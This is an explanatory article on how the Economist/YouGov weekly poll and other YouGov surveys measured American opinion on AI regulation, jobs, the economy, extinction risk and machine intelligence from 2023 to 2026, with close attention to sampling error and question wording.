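# AI questions in the Economist/YouGov poll, 2023–2025

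## How the poll works and which AI questions belong to it

The Economist/YouGov poll is a weekly online survey of American adult citizens. *The Economist*, the London news magazine, sponsors it, and YouGov, a British polling and market research firm, does the interviewing. Each round, or wave, usually takes three or four days and reaches 1,500 to 1,700 people. Most of the questions concern the president, the economy and whatever is in the news that week. Since 2023 the news has sometimes included artificial intelligence, and the poll has then asked whether the government should regulate AI and how it will affect jobs and the economy.

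YouGov runs many AI surveys besides the weekly poll, using the same pool of respondents and publishing the results in much the same format, so their results are easy to confuse with the poll's. To interpret any of the percentages, a reader needs to know which survey the question came from and how far chance alone could have moved the result.

### From panel to sample

The respondents come from YouGov's opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys for pay, so they are not a random sample of the population. The textbook theory of sampling error depends on a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. YouGov tries to compensate for not having one by matching and then weighting.

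YouGov matches its respondents to a sample that represents the whole population. For the wave of May 20–23, 2023, YouGov (2023) drew that sample at random from the 2019 American Community Survey, a very large household survey by the US Census Bureau, and balanced it by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration. The sample sets how many people of each kind the poll needs, such as young women with degrees in the South, and YouGov fills those places with similar people from its panel. YouGov also uses matching in polls for university clients. For George Washington University's *GW Politics Poll 2024 Presidential Election Panel* (2024), it interviewed 3,848 people and matched them down to 2,750 on gender, age, race and education.

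YouGov does not appear to trim the weekly poll's sample this way after the interviews. For the wave of September 5–8, 2025, YouGov (2025) reported that 1,989 people started the questionnaire after screening. It removed 175 who quit partway, 130 who finished in under five minutes, 13 who failed attention checks and 27 for other data quality problems. That leaves exactly the 1,644 in the published results, so any matching presumably happens earlier, when YouGov picks its respondents. Losses vary a lot from wave to wave. For example, 28% of starters (694 of 2,455) quit partway on August 9–11, 2025, compared with 9% in September (YouGov, 2025).

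Finally, YouGov weights the responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on gender, age, race, education, voter registration, turnout and vote in the 2020 and 2024 elections, and party identification. For party identification, it uses the answer each person gave around November 8, 2024, so that later changes do not distort the weights. In September 2025 the weights ranged from 0.052 to 6.605, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted about 127 times as much as the least heavily weighted.

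YouGov's party weighting targets have changed since the first AI questions, from 34% Democrats and 31% Republicans in May 2023 to 31% and 33% in September 2025. The effect on a trend is small. If Democrats gave some answer 20 points more often than Republicans, with everyone else halfway between, the new targets would lower the national figure by about half a point even if no one changed their mind.

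YouGov publishes the results of a wave as toplines and crosstabs. Toplines give the whole sample's answers to each question, in order. Crosstabs break down those answers by sex, race, age, income, 2024 vote, ideology and party, and give the number of people in each column. They group people by party in two ways, counting independents who lean toward a party either as independents or as members of that party. In a September 2025 wave, the first grouping had 523 Democrats, 665 independents and 456 Republicans, and the second had 716 Democrats, 337 independents and 591 Republicans. YouGov uses the first grouping in its articles. In its article on that wave, it reported that 74% of Democrats expected higher inflation. With leaners included, the figure would have been 76%.

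### The waves that asked about AI

The crosstabs open with a list of tables, which is the quickest way to see what a wave covered. The list for August 9–11, 2025 has 55 numbered questions, none of them about AI. Their subjects include gerrymandering, the Jeffrey Epstein investigation, an advertisement with the actress Sydney Sweeney and the speed at which people play podcasts. The list for September 5–8 has 46 questions, including one on the effect of AI on the US economy and one on whether AI will create or remove jobs. These two appear together in a long series of economic questions, between one on spending or saving extra money and one on changes in income.

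The earliest poll on record with AI questions, in May 2023, had a more obvious trigger. The week before, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked senators to regulate AI. YouGov asked about regulation, how often people used AI tools and what for, and whether text-generating programs such as ChatGPT would be good or bad for society.

YouGov asked about AI more often in 2026. The February 13–16 wave covered use of AI, trust in it, corporate investment, jobs and the economy (YouGov, 2026). The March 6–9 wave covered AI's effects on society and limits on its military use (YouGov, 2026), and the May 9–11 wave added a question on whether development was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026).

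| Wave of the weekly poll | AI questions |
|---|---|
| May 20–23, 2023 | Regulation; use of AI; effect of text tools on society |
| August 9–11, 2025 | None in the published list |
| September 5–8, 2025 | Effect on the economy; effect on the number of jobs |
| February 13–16, 2026 | Use; trust; investment; jobs; economy |
| March 6–9, 2026 | Effects on society and the economy; military use |
| May 9–11, 2026 | Pace of development; long-term effects; jobs and the economy |

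This inventory is a minimum. A weekly poll has about 150 waves in three years, and only the August and September 2025 entries are based on complete lists of tables. The others are based on YouGov articles, which exist only for waves that asked about AI. Two more waves from that summer give a little more evidence that AI questions were rare. None of the first 31 questions from August 1–4 (YouGov, 2025) or the first 27 from August 29–September 2 (YouGov, 2025) was about AI.

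YouGov does not publish every question, so even a complete list of the published ones can miss some. It left eight questions unreported in the August 1–4 wave, one in the August 9–11 wave and one in September.

The largest gap in the data is 2024. The weekly poll ran as usual in that election year, sometimes with larger samples than normal. For example, YouGov (2024) interviewed 1,813 adults from March 30 to April 2. But the count includes no complete list from 2024, and it is unclear whether any wave that year included an AI question. A straight line between the 2023 and 2025 results on a chart would therefore be a guess about 2024.

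### Other surveys on the same panel

YouGov asked about AI in 2024 in its own surveys. These topical surveys are headed "YouGov Survey" and a subject, while the weekly poll's documents carry *The Economist*'s name. They are smaller than the weekly poll, with around 1,100 adult citizens and a margin of error near ±4 points. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), with 1,145 people, and YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), with 1,043, ran at almost the same time in March 2024. YouGov's *AI and Jobs* (2024) followed in August, and YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025) in April 2025.

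The firm's daily polls are another separate product, and they put a single question to a large number of people within one day. Sample sizes vary widely. YouGov (2024) surveyed 2,677 US adults on June 19, 2024, while YouGov (2024) surveyed 7,465 on June 11. Samples this large considerably reduce sampling error, but they don't correct any bias in the panel itself.

YouGov also keeps long-running trackers, which repeat the same question at fixed intervals. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) uses two of them, both updated twice a year. In one, YouGov asks working adults how worried they are that their own job will be automated, and in the other, it asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

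Finally, YouGov runs polls for paying clients, including CBS News and Yahoo. YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 adults for the Yahoo poll of October 23–27, 2025. That poll opens with the same question about the direction of the country as the weekly poll. A newspaper that credits "a YouGov poll" could mean any of these.

YouGov's own articles sometimes mix results from the weekly poll with results from its other surveys. Its write-up of the May 2023 wave compares views of AI text tools with answers to the same question in January. The January figures probably come from YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2023), a separate survey of 1,000 adults about ChatGPT, conducted on January 24–27. If so, the apparent trend in the weekly poll comes from comparing two different surveys.

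The Economist/YouGov poll has asked about AI regulation and jobs, which YouGov's topical surveys also cover. Two other subjects that people tend to associate with the poll, AI's threat to humanity and machines surpassing human intelligence, have so far turned up only in other surveys. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a topical survey of 1,128 adults on August 14–16, 2025, asked what was most likely to cause human extinction. YouGov's tracker *Robot intelligence*, which surveys 1,001 to 1,085 adults per wave, asks about machines surpassing human intelligence. The weekly poll may have covered either subject too, since many of its questionnaires are unaccounted for, but figures on extinction or machine intelligence should be attributed to the survey they came from.

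### How large a difference has to be

The September 2025 wave is a convenient case for working out the sampling error. The margin of error is the range within which chance alone would usually move a result, conventionally in 95 samples out of 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an answer that half of them give, it is

1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*).

A simple random sample of 1,644 people would have a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points. YouGov reports 3.4 points for this wave, which it rounds to "approximately 3.5%" in its write-up. The margin is larger because of weighting. When some people count for much more than others, the results are only as precise as those from a smaller sample. Here, weighting increases the margin by a factor of 3.4 / 2.4, or about 1.4.

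Readers can check that factor with a standard approximation, which multiplies the margin by √(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights and their average is one. In September *s* was 1.009, which gives a factor of 1.42 and a margin of 3.4 points. The same formula gives 3.5 points for August 9–11 and 3.3 for August 1–4, the margins YouGov published. The September sample of 1,644 people was about as precise as a random sample of 815.

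The margin of error is larger for a gap between two groups, because each group is small and both estimates can be off. For groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*₁ + 0.25/*n*₂), again multiplied by 1.4. For 523 Democrats and 456 Republicans, it is 6.3 points before the adjustment for weighting and 8.8 after it.

| Comparison | Respondents | If random | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
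| Democrats and Republicans | 523 and 456 | 6.3 points | about 9 points |
| Under 30 and 65 or over | 359 and 350 | 7.4 points | about 10 points |
| Two full waves | about 1,644 each | 3.4 points | about 5 points |

A smaller gap may still be real, but chance alone could explain it. For example, when the weekly poll asked whether the economy was getting better or worse, the share answering "worse" was 50% on August 1–4, 52% on August 29–September 2 and 54% on September 5–8. This 4-point rise may be a real trend, but it is smaller than the yardstick. The share calling the economy "poor" rose from 28% to 39% over the two months to September, and that 11-point rise is well above the yardstick.

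These margins are approximate. They are calculated for answers near 50%, and shrink to about 60% of their size for an answer given by 10% of people. They also rely on the assumption that weighting reduces precision by the same factor in every group, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Among the 1,487 registered voters in the September sample, the factor was closer to 1.2.

A more serious limit is that the calculation covers only chance. Question wording can shift answers by more than any of these margins. The May 2023 wave asked how heavily the government should regulate AI, while the March 2024 topical survey on regulation began by asking whether the technology industry should be more or less regulated than it is. Someone who wants heavy regulation and believes it already exists would call for heavy regulation in the first survey but not for an increase in the second.

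YouGov's weighting can correct for the traits it includes, but none of them measures how comfortable a person is with technology. People who join a panel to take online surveys for pay may well be more used to software than others of the same age, education and politics. This might hardly matter for a question about presidential approval, but it could matter a good deal for one about how often someone uses AI, and a larger sample from the same panel would not reveal this bias.

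## What the weekly poll found on regulation, jobs and the economy

The weekly poll's known AI results from 2023 to 2025 come from only two waves, in May 2023 and September 2025. YouGov says it did not repeat the September questions on jobs and the economy until February 2026. The known write-ups of these results are from YouGov and other news sites, and no article in *The Economist* using them has been found.

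### Regulation and AI text tools in May 2023

YouGov interviewed 1,500 adults on May 20–23, 2023, just after Sam Altman's Senate testimony, and asked whether the government should regulate AI heavily, somewhat or not at all. Science & Enterprise (2023), a science news site, reported that 35% chose heavy regulation, 37% chose some, 8% chose none and 21% were not sure. That means nine in ten of those who gave an opinion wanted at least some regulation.

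The combined figure of 72% is slightly weaker evidence of support for regulation than it appears. Two of the three answers favor regulation, and "somewhat" could mean anything from a labeling rule to a licensing system. Someone content with existing law could also have chosen it. The 8% is easier to interpret. It means that very few people wanted the government to stay out altogether.

Similar shares of Democrats (79%) and Republicans (73%) supported some or heavy regulation, and the gap could be due to chance. Support was lower among independents, 29% of whom were not sure. Given the national figure of 72%, about 64% of independents must have favored regulation, leaving only about 7% opposed.

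Age made more of a difference. Heavy regulation was the choice of 27% of adults under 30 and 41% of those 65 or over, a gap larger than the 10 points or so that chance might produce. YouGov also found that 43% of adults under 45 used AI tools at least somewhat often, compared with 8% of older adults. Science & Enterprise reported that 35% of AI users wanted heavy regulation, the same as the public as a whole, and another 49% wanted some. Those answers don't fit the idea that familiarity with AI makes people more relaxed about regulation.

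People who used AI regularly had a much better opinion of it. Asked about AI text tools, 34% of all adults thought they would be bad for society and 19% good, while 24% expected a neutral effect and 23% were not sure. Among people who used AI at least somewhat often, 52% said good and 11% bad. People who like a technology are more likely to take it up, so this doesn't show that using AI changed anyone's mind.

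YouGov added that the share of under-45s who saw a benefit to society had risen by 10 points since January. The January figures probably come from YouGov's separate ChatGPT survey, in which 13% of adults expected AI text tools to be good for society and 36% expected them to be bad. About 20% of under-45s in that survey said good, so the May figure for that group must have been about 30%.

The rise is probably real, even though it comes from comparing two surveys. YouGov drew both samples from the same panel by the same method. With 422 under-45s in January and perhaps 600 in May, chance would rarely move the figure by more than 6 or 7 points. Most of the national rise, from 13% to 19%, came from this age group. The share expecting harm hardly changed, while "not sure" fell from 28% to 23%, so most of the new optimists may previously have been undecided.

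### Jobs and the economy in September 2025

In the September 5–8 wave, YouGov asked whether advances in AI would increase, decrease or not affect the number of jobs available in the US. It found that 64% expected a decrease, 8% an increase and 9% no effect, while 19% were not sure. The wave's only other AI question was about AI's effect on the US economy, with five possible answers from "entirely positive" to "entirely negative". The table below adds the two positive answers together and the two negative ones together.

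| Group | Fewer jobs | More jobs | Economy: negative | Economy: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 64% | 8% | 42% | 16% |
| Democrats | 70% | 7% | 44% | 13% |
| Independents | 64% | 5% | 43% | 11% |
| Republicans | 58% | 13% | 39% | 22% |
| 18–29 | 58% | 9% | 42% | 26% |
| 30–44 | 66% | 8% | 41% | 18% |
| 45–64 | 67% | 8% | 44% | 9% |
| 65 and over | 62% | 6% | 41% | 12% |

The first row differs from YouGov's article on the wave, which put the national figures for the economy at 44% negative and 13% positive. Adding two rounded percentages shifts a total by one point at most, so rounding can't explain the difference. Someone probably copied from the wrong column, because 44% and 13% are exactly the figures for Democrats in YouGov's crosstabs. The toplines and crosstabs both show 42% negative and 16% positive nationally, so those are the figures to use. The error makes the public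 look gloomier than it was, with a 31-point gap between negative and positive answers instead of 26.

On jobs, the 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is larger than the 9 points or so that chance could explain. The age differences are too small to rely on. The widest, between adults under 30 and those aged 45 to 64, is 9 points, and chance could explain nearly all of it. Adults 65 and over look less worried than the middle-aged mainly because 24% of them were not sure. Among white respondents, 67% expected fewer jobs, compared with 52% of Hispanic respondents. This gap is larger than the one between the parties, but YouGov's article doesn't mention it.

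About the same share of every age group expected AI to have a negative effect on the economy, but under-30s were less often unsure and roughly twice as likely as older people to expect a positive effect. The parties also differed little in how many expected a negative effect and more in how many expected a positive one. Among all adults, 64% expected fewer jobs but only 42% expected a negative effect on the economy, so at least 22% expected job losses without expecting a negative effect on the economy overall.

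The weekly poll has no earlier jobs question to compare with this one. In its ChatGPT survey of January 2023, YouGov asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs, on a scale from "many more" to "many fewer", and 45% expected fewer jobs while 14% expected more. Some of the rise to 64% may come from the change in wording, so the two figures don't reliably show how much opinion changed.

Wording is a less convincing explanation for the parties' reversal. In January 2023, 52% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats expected fewer jobs. By September 2025, the share was 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. The gap had swung by 21 points, and chance would usually account for a swing of no more than about 13.

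The change of president may explain more of this shift than AI does. Joe Biden was in office in January 2023 and Donald Trump in September 2025, and partisans tend to be more pessimistic about the economy when the other party holds the presidency. In the September poll, 85% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans thought the economy was getting worse. That 60-point gap is much larger than the partisan gap on AI and jobs.

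### The questions YouGov repeated in 2026

YouGov repeated both September questions word for word in a poll of 1,682 adults on February 13–16, 2026. In that poll, 63% expected fewer jobs and 7% expected more, while 45% expected a negative effect on the economy and 17% expected a positive one. None of these figures had moved by more than 3 points since September, and chance could easily produce changes that small.

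The positive share is 16% in YouGov's article and 17% in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. This time, rounding is enough to explain the difference. Among adults aged 18 to 29, RealClearPolling reported 22% positive and 42% negative, close to September's 26% and 42%.

The questions appeared in different contexts in the two polls, which could have affected the answers. In September they were part of a long series on the economy. In February they followed questions about people's use of AI and their trust in it, and 58% had just said they trusted it not much or not at all. The results were still the same, which is some evidence that the answers don't depend heavily on the preceding questions.

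YouGov asked the economy question again on May 29–June 1. The sample was 1,604 adults, according to *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026). Using the same answer categories as before, YouGov found 41% negative and 17% positive. Opinion on AI and the economy therefore hardly changed in nine months.

| Question | Results | Usable as a trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of US jobs | Fewer: 64% (Sept. 2025), 63% (Feb. 2026) | Yes |
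| Effect on the US economy | Negative: 42% (Sept. 2025), 45% (Feb. 2026), 41% (May 29–June 1, 2026) | Yes |
| Pace of development | Too fast: 71% (May 9–11, 2026), 65% (May 29–June 1, 2026) | Not directly, because the answer options changed |
| Use of AI | At least somewhat often: about 25% (May 2023); regularly: 23% (Feb. 2026), 22% (March 2026) | Only within 2026 |
| Government regulation | Some or heavy: 72% (May 2023) | No known repeat |
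| Effect on society | Text tools bad: 34% (May 2023); AI negative: 47% (March 2026) | No, because the questions differ |

Comparing the figures on use is misleading because the questions were worded differently. The figures show no increase in Americans' use of AI between May 2023 and early 2026, but many people in 2023 must have been thinking of something other than chatbots. In January 2023, YouGov found that 23% used "AI tools" at least somewhat often, while only 6% had used ChatGPT to generate text.

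Results on AI's effects on society are also hard to compare across surveys. In the March 6–9, 2026 wave, 47% expected the effects to be entirely or mostly negative, 16% entirely or mostly positive, and 27% evenly balanced. Two months earlier, in a separate survey of 1,133 adults, YouGov (2026) had asked the same question with milder options, and 26% chose "very positive" or "somewhat positive". The 10-point difference does not by itself show that optimism fell, because it is easier to call AI "somewhat positive" than to say that its benefits outweigh its harms.

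As in 2023, regular AI users were the exception, with 39% in March expecting AI to have positive effects on society and 26% expecting negative ones. Among people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves, 4% expected positive effects and 62% expected negative ones.

Regulation is the largest gap in the series because no later wave is known to have repeated the May 2023 question. YouGov asked in February 2026 whether government regulation should increase or decrease, but only for greenhouse gases, oil drilling, wildlife habitats and pesticides. A separate survey of 1,099 adults on March 31–April 2 (YouGov, 2026) used different answer options, such as "much more regulated", so its results aren't comparable with those from May 2023. The weekly poll therefore can't show whether support for regulating AI has grown since 2023.

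### Whether AI is moving too fast

In its May 9–11, 2026 poll, YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. The "too fast" share was 77% among Democrats, 69% among independents and 68% among Republicans, a party gap that is borderline statistically significant. The age gap is clearer, with 64% of under-30s and 79% of people 65 or over saying "too fast." Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), on the growing backlash against AI, cited the national result as "over 70%."

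Three weeks later, YouGov reported 65%. The 6-point fall is slightly more than chance would normally produce, but the answer options also seem to have changed. The May 9–11 results add up to 100%, which leaves no room for "not sure". The May 29–June 1 results are 65% too fast, 22% about right and 1% too slow, which add up to 88%. The other 12% were presumably not sure.

Excluding those people, 74% of respondents said AI was moving too fast, 25% said the pace was about right and 1% said it was too slow. The "too fast" share is very close to the earlier result, if anything slightly higher. With the same exclusion, roughly 78% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, also close to the figures from early May.

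Only independents look different, at about 76% after the adjustment compared with 69% before. About a fifth of them chose none of the three answers in the later wave. Some may have settled for "about right" when YouGov gave them no way to say they were unsure. The two waves give no good evidence that concern about the pace of AI eased in May.

### New questions in 2026

Several of the 2026 questions had no equivalent in 2023 or 2025. In February, 54% of adults thought companies were investing too much in AI, 22% about the right amount and 4% too little. In early May, YouGov found that 51% of people were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 25% were optimistic. Democrats were more pessimistic (59%) than independents (50%) or Republicans (46%). Under-30s were the most optimistic, at 33%.

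These younger optimists were also the most worried about their own livelihoods. Among adults under 30, 60% were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs that they or their families depended on, compared with 51% of all adults. AI may not be the whole reason. In September 2025, when the poll asked employed people about losing their jobs for any reason, 54% of those under 30 were very or somewhat worried, compared with 37% of those aged 45 to 64. Many older adults are also retired and may have no job in the family to lose.

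The widest party split came in March 2026, during a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of Defense. Anthropic wanted to keep its tools out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. YouGov found that 44% of adults thought AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools, and 25% thought the military should be able to use them as it wished. Democrats favored the companies by 64% to 10%, and Republicans favored the military by 47% to 24%. Because the question set a company against the Trump administration, the answers probably reflect opinions of the administration as well as opinions about AI.

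In the May 29–June 1 wave, 60% of adults said they would oppose building a data center in their community, and 24% said they would support it. Majorities of both Democrats (64%) and Republicans (52%) were opposed.

That wave also brought the weekly poll closer to machine intelligence and human extinction, two subjects that had previously appeared only in other YouGov surveys. YouGov asked how AI's thinking and reasoning compared with that of humans at present, not whether machines would one day surpass people. Overall, 43% said AI's was worse, 21% said about the same and 17% said better. Among adults under 45, 48% said the same or better, compared with 31% of older adults.

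YouGov asked whether respondents agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. It adapted the statement from a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning about the technology, but did not tell respondents whose claim it was. Of those polled, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. YouGov concluded that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat, but the question can't support that conclusion, because someone who believes superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone should also disagree that it certainly will.

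When YouGov asked about AI's risks again on September 18–21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered them very serious, according to its article *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). This 24-point gap between the parties is twice the one on jobs a year earlier, though counting only the strongest answer may explain part of the difference. In May, 48% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought it very unlikely that AI's economic gains would benefit everyone, but majorities of both parties thought it at least slightly unlikely. The rising concern in the article's title need not conflict with the steady answers on jobs and the economy, since the last known results on those questions are from February and early June.

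## What YouGov's other surveys found on extinction and machine intelligence

The weekly poll's only known question about human extinction was worded as a certainty, and half of Americans disagreed. In separate surveys since April 2023, YouGov has asked the milder question of how concerned people are, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The answer options range from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned", and people can also say they are not sure.

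### The extinction series

The table shows the known results. The last column gives the share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative, where there is a figure from about the same time.

| Dates | Sample | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Negative for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 46% | – |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 18% | 46% | – |
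| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 43% | – |
| March 14–18, 2024 | 1,073 citizens | 15% | 39% | 42% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | 36% | 34% |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 14% | 37% | 40% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 16% | 43% | 47% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 18% | 45% | 46% |

In the first poll, YouGov asked about extinction right after a question about pausing AI development that quoted a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Later that month it ran a second poll to find out whether this had inflated the result. This time it asked about extinction before the pause, listed AI among nine possible causes, and skipped the concern question for the 10% who thought AI could not possibly end humanity. Again, 46% were concerned. The order of the questions can't have mattered much, unless the changes happened to cancel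 out.

The November 2023 figure comes from a one-day poll, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). Nanji reported the late 2024 figure in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* for MarketingProfs, a marketing website. The results from March 2024 on come from YouGov's topical surveys. A change between two of these surveys is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about 5.5 points.

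The drop from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024 is well above that. The rise that YouGov (2025) reported, from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June 2025, is only just above it, but the 2026 result supports YouGov's finding. The three surveys from March 2024 to March 2025 average 37% and the two since then average 44%, a 7-point difference with a margin of error of less than 4 points.

The fall in concern is less certain than the rise, because the type of survey changed during the fall. In the one-day poll of November 2023, 11% were not sure, compared with 16% in YouGov's March 2024 survey. Among people who gave an opinion, 48% were concerned in November 2023 and 47% in March 2024, so the apparent 4-point drop among all respondents may only reflect more people choosing "not sure". Among those with an opinion, concern was 43% in March 2025 and 54% in spring 2026, the highest of the four surveys.

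### Differences by party and age

These figures add the "very" and "somewhat" concerned together, so rounding could put any of them off by a point.

| Group | March 2024 | March 2025 | March 31–April 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 38% | 52% |
| Independents | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Republicans | 43% | 35% | 48% |
| 18–29 | 38% | 27% | 43% |
| 30–44 | 35% | 42% | 43% |
| 45–64 | 48% | 41% | 48% |
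| 65 and over | 33% | 35% | 44% |

Chance could explain the gap between Democrats and Republicans in each of the three surveys. In the last year of the series, concern rose by 14 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans, both more than the 10 points or so that chance might produce. Republicans became more worried about extinction with a Republican in the White House, so this trend doesn't look like the partisan reaction that probably shaped answers about jobs.

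The age pattern reversed. In the second April 2023 poll, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of people 65 or over. By March 2025, the shares were 27% and 35%. Under-30s are roughly a fifth of adult citizens, so their 33-point drop would account for six or seven of the nine points by which national concern fell. These groups are small, but the drop is far larger than chance would explain, and YouGov had also found more concern among younger adults in its much larger first poll.

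It isn't clear why young people became less worried. Growing used to chatbots may not explain it, because in the surveys that measured familiarity with AI, people who were more familiar with it were more concerned about extinction. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, according to Nanji, concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points above the national figure.

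### What people mean by "concerned"

The nonprofit research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) objected that the question can be understood in several ways. Respondents might be reporting how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel about it, or some mixture. Almost everyone thinks the end of the human race would be bad, so someone who thinks it very unlikely could still reasonably answer "very concerned".

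Some of YouGov's results suggest that people distinguish between how likely they think extinction is and how concerned they are about it. In April 2023, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, 44% thought extinction was likely and 46% were concerned. If the severity of extinction were inflating concern about AI, the gap between those two figures would probably be larger.

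"Likely" is also a loose measure. In the same poll, 25% thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, and it is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans would put a substantial probability on that. The figure for AI was much higher, at 44%, but some of those respondents must have been using "likely" just as loosely.

Naming a particular cause also seems to raise concern. Early in the April poll, before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked about human extinction in general, and 43% were concerned. Later in the poll, 66% were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because extinction by nuclear weapons is a form of human extinction. In February 2026, YouGov asked a similar question about "a technology" instead of AI. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*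 reported that 41% were concerned. That is slightly fewer than the 45% who were concerned about AI alone a month later, a difference in the same direction that could be chance.

Rethink Priorities ran its own poll in April 2023. It surveyed 2,444 adults through the platform Prolific and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the US population. It asked about worry and likelihood separately, and specified time frames in the likelihood questions.

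| Measure | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, April 2023) | 46% |
| AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity, no time limit (YouGov, April 2023) | 44% |
| AI extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | 22% |
| AI extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years (Rethink Priorities) | 9% |
| AI among up to three likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov, August 2025) | 16% |
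| AI the single likeliest cause of extinction (Rethink Priorities) | 4% |

The time limit can't fully explain the drop from 44% to 22%. Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely" as an answer, which probably attracted people who would have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll. Still, the results make it difficult to interpret YouGov's 46% as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone. Rethink Priorities also estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about negative effects of any kind from AI.

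The figures for AI are lower still when people have to choose between causes of extinction, but these measure how AI ranks against other threats. Someone can think AI is quite dangerous and nuclear war more so. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 55% put nuclear war among their three likeliest causes. AI was chosen by 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans. That gap may reflect views on climate change more than views on AI, because respondents had only three choices and 56% of Democrats used one on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

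The concern question probably measures, in part, people's general mood about AI. Since 2024, concern about extinction has fallen and risen along with the share expecting negative effects on society. Between March and June 2025, YouGov also found that the shares of people very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity rose by about 5 points each. Similarly, Rethink Priorities found that individuals' worry about AI was more closely related to whether they expected it to do more harm than good than to whether they expected extinction.

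Because the wording stayed the same, the increase from 37% to 45% still shows that people became more negative about AI. But it doesn't show that 8% of Americans changed their estimate of the risk of extinction. Concern about extinction is also mild compared with other concerns. In the 2026 survey, YouGov found that 18% were very concerned about extinction, 45% about the replacement of human jobs and 63% about deepfakes.

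Rethink Priorities also tested YouGov's results on a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. In its first April poll, YouGov had found 69% in favor and 13% against. In the second, YouGov randomly assigned people to see no arguments, arguments for a pause, or arguments on both sides, and support ranged only from 57% to 61%. Rethink Priorities used a more neutral description and a neutral answer option, and found 51% in favor and 25% against.

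### Whether AI will surpass people

In its March 2024 survey, YouGov also asked how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people. 44% thought it likely and another 14% thought it had already happened. The figures were 47% and 13% in March 2025, and 44% and 10% in spring 2026. The combined shares were 58%, 60% and 54%, so there is no sign that more people have come to expect superhuman AI. The share answering "not likely at all" rose from 8% in 2024 to 14% in 2026, a larger increase than chance would normally produce.

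Surprisingly, concern about extinction rose by 8 points from March 2025 to spring 2026, while belief in superhuman AI stayed flat or fell. Many people who worry about AI ending humanity may be thinking of weapons, accidents or what other people will do with AI, rather than a machine that outthinks everyone.

Americans also don't seem to expect AI to improve much. In the 2026 survey, 26% said AI was already better than professionals at scientific research, and 28% said it would be in ten years. For surgery, the figures were 14% and 21%.

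In YouGov's longest-running question on machine intelligence, people choose the statement about robots they agree with most: that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that robots will be able to surpass humans in the future, or that they never will. Our World in Data (2026) charts the answers from January 2021 onward.

The drawback is the word "robots", since for most Americans a question about robots may not be quite the same as one about AI. When YouGov asked in March 2024 what first came to mind when people thought of AI, 21% chose robots and 19% chatbots. Someone impressed by ChatGPT could still doubt that "most robots" are clever.

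Small changes in wording also affect answers about AI's present abilities. In a 2026 survey described in YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 33% said AI could think better than "the average person", about twice the 17% who rated it above humans in the weekly poll. The average person is presumably easier to beat than humans in general, who include experts.

### Answers that seem to conflict

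A much-quoted result from YouGov's October 2025 poll for Yahoo seems to contradict these findings. According to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025), 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If most Americans also thought AI would destroy humanity, as the headline states, at least 11% must have called both outcomes likely.

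The 61% is also hard to reconcile with YouGov's other surveys. Only 24% of respondents in March 2025 and 27% in spring 2026 thought AI was unlikely to surpass people. Opinion almost certainly didn't swing to 61% and back between those surveys. More plausibly, the figure was higher because respondents were rating predictions one at a time instead of answering a single question about whether AI would surpass people.

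Separate ratings don't have to add up to 100%. Someone who sees an even chance of AI surpassing humans could reasonably call it "somewhat likely" that it will and "somewhat likely" that it never will. A news article that reports only one of those answers will make that person look like a firm believer or a firm skeptic.

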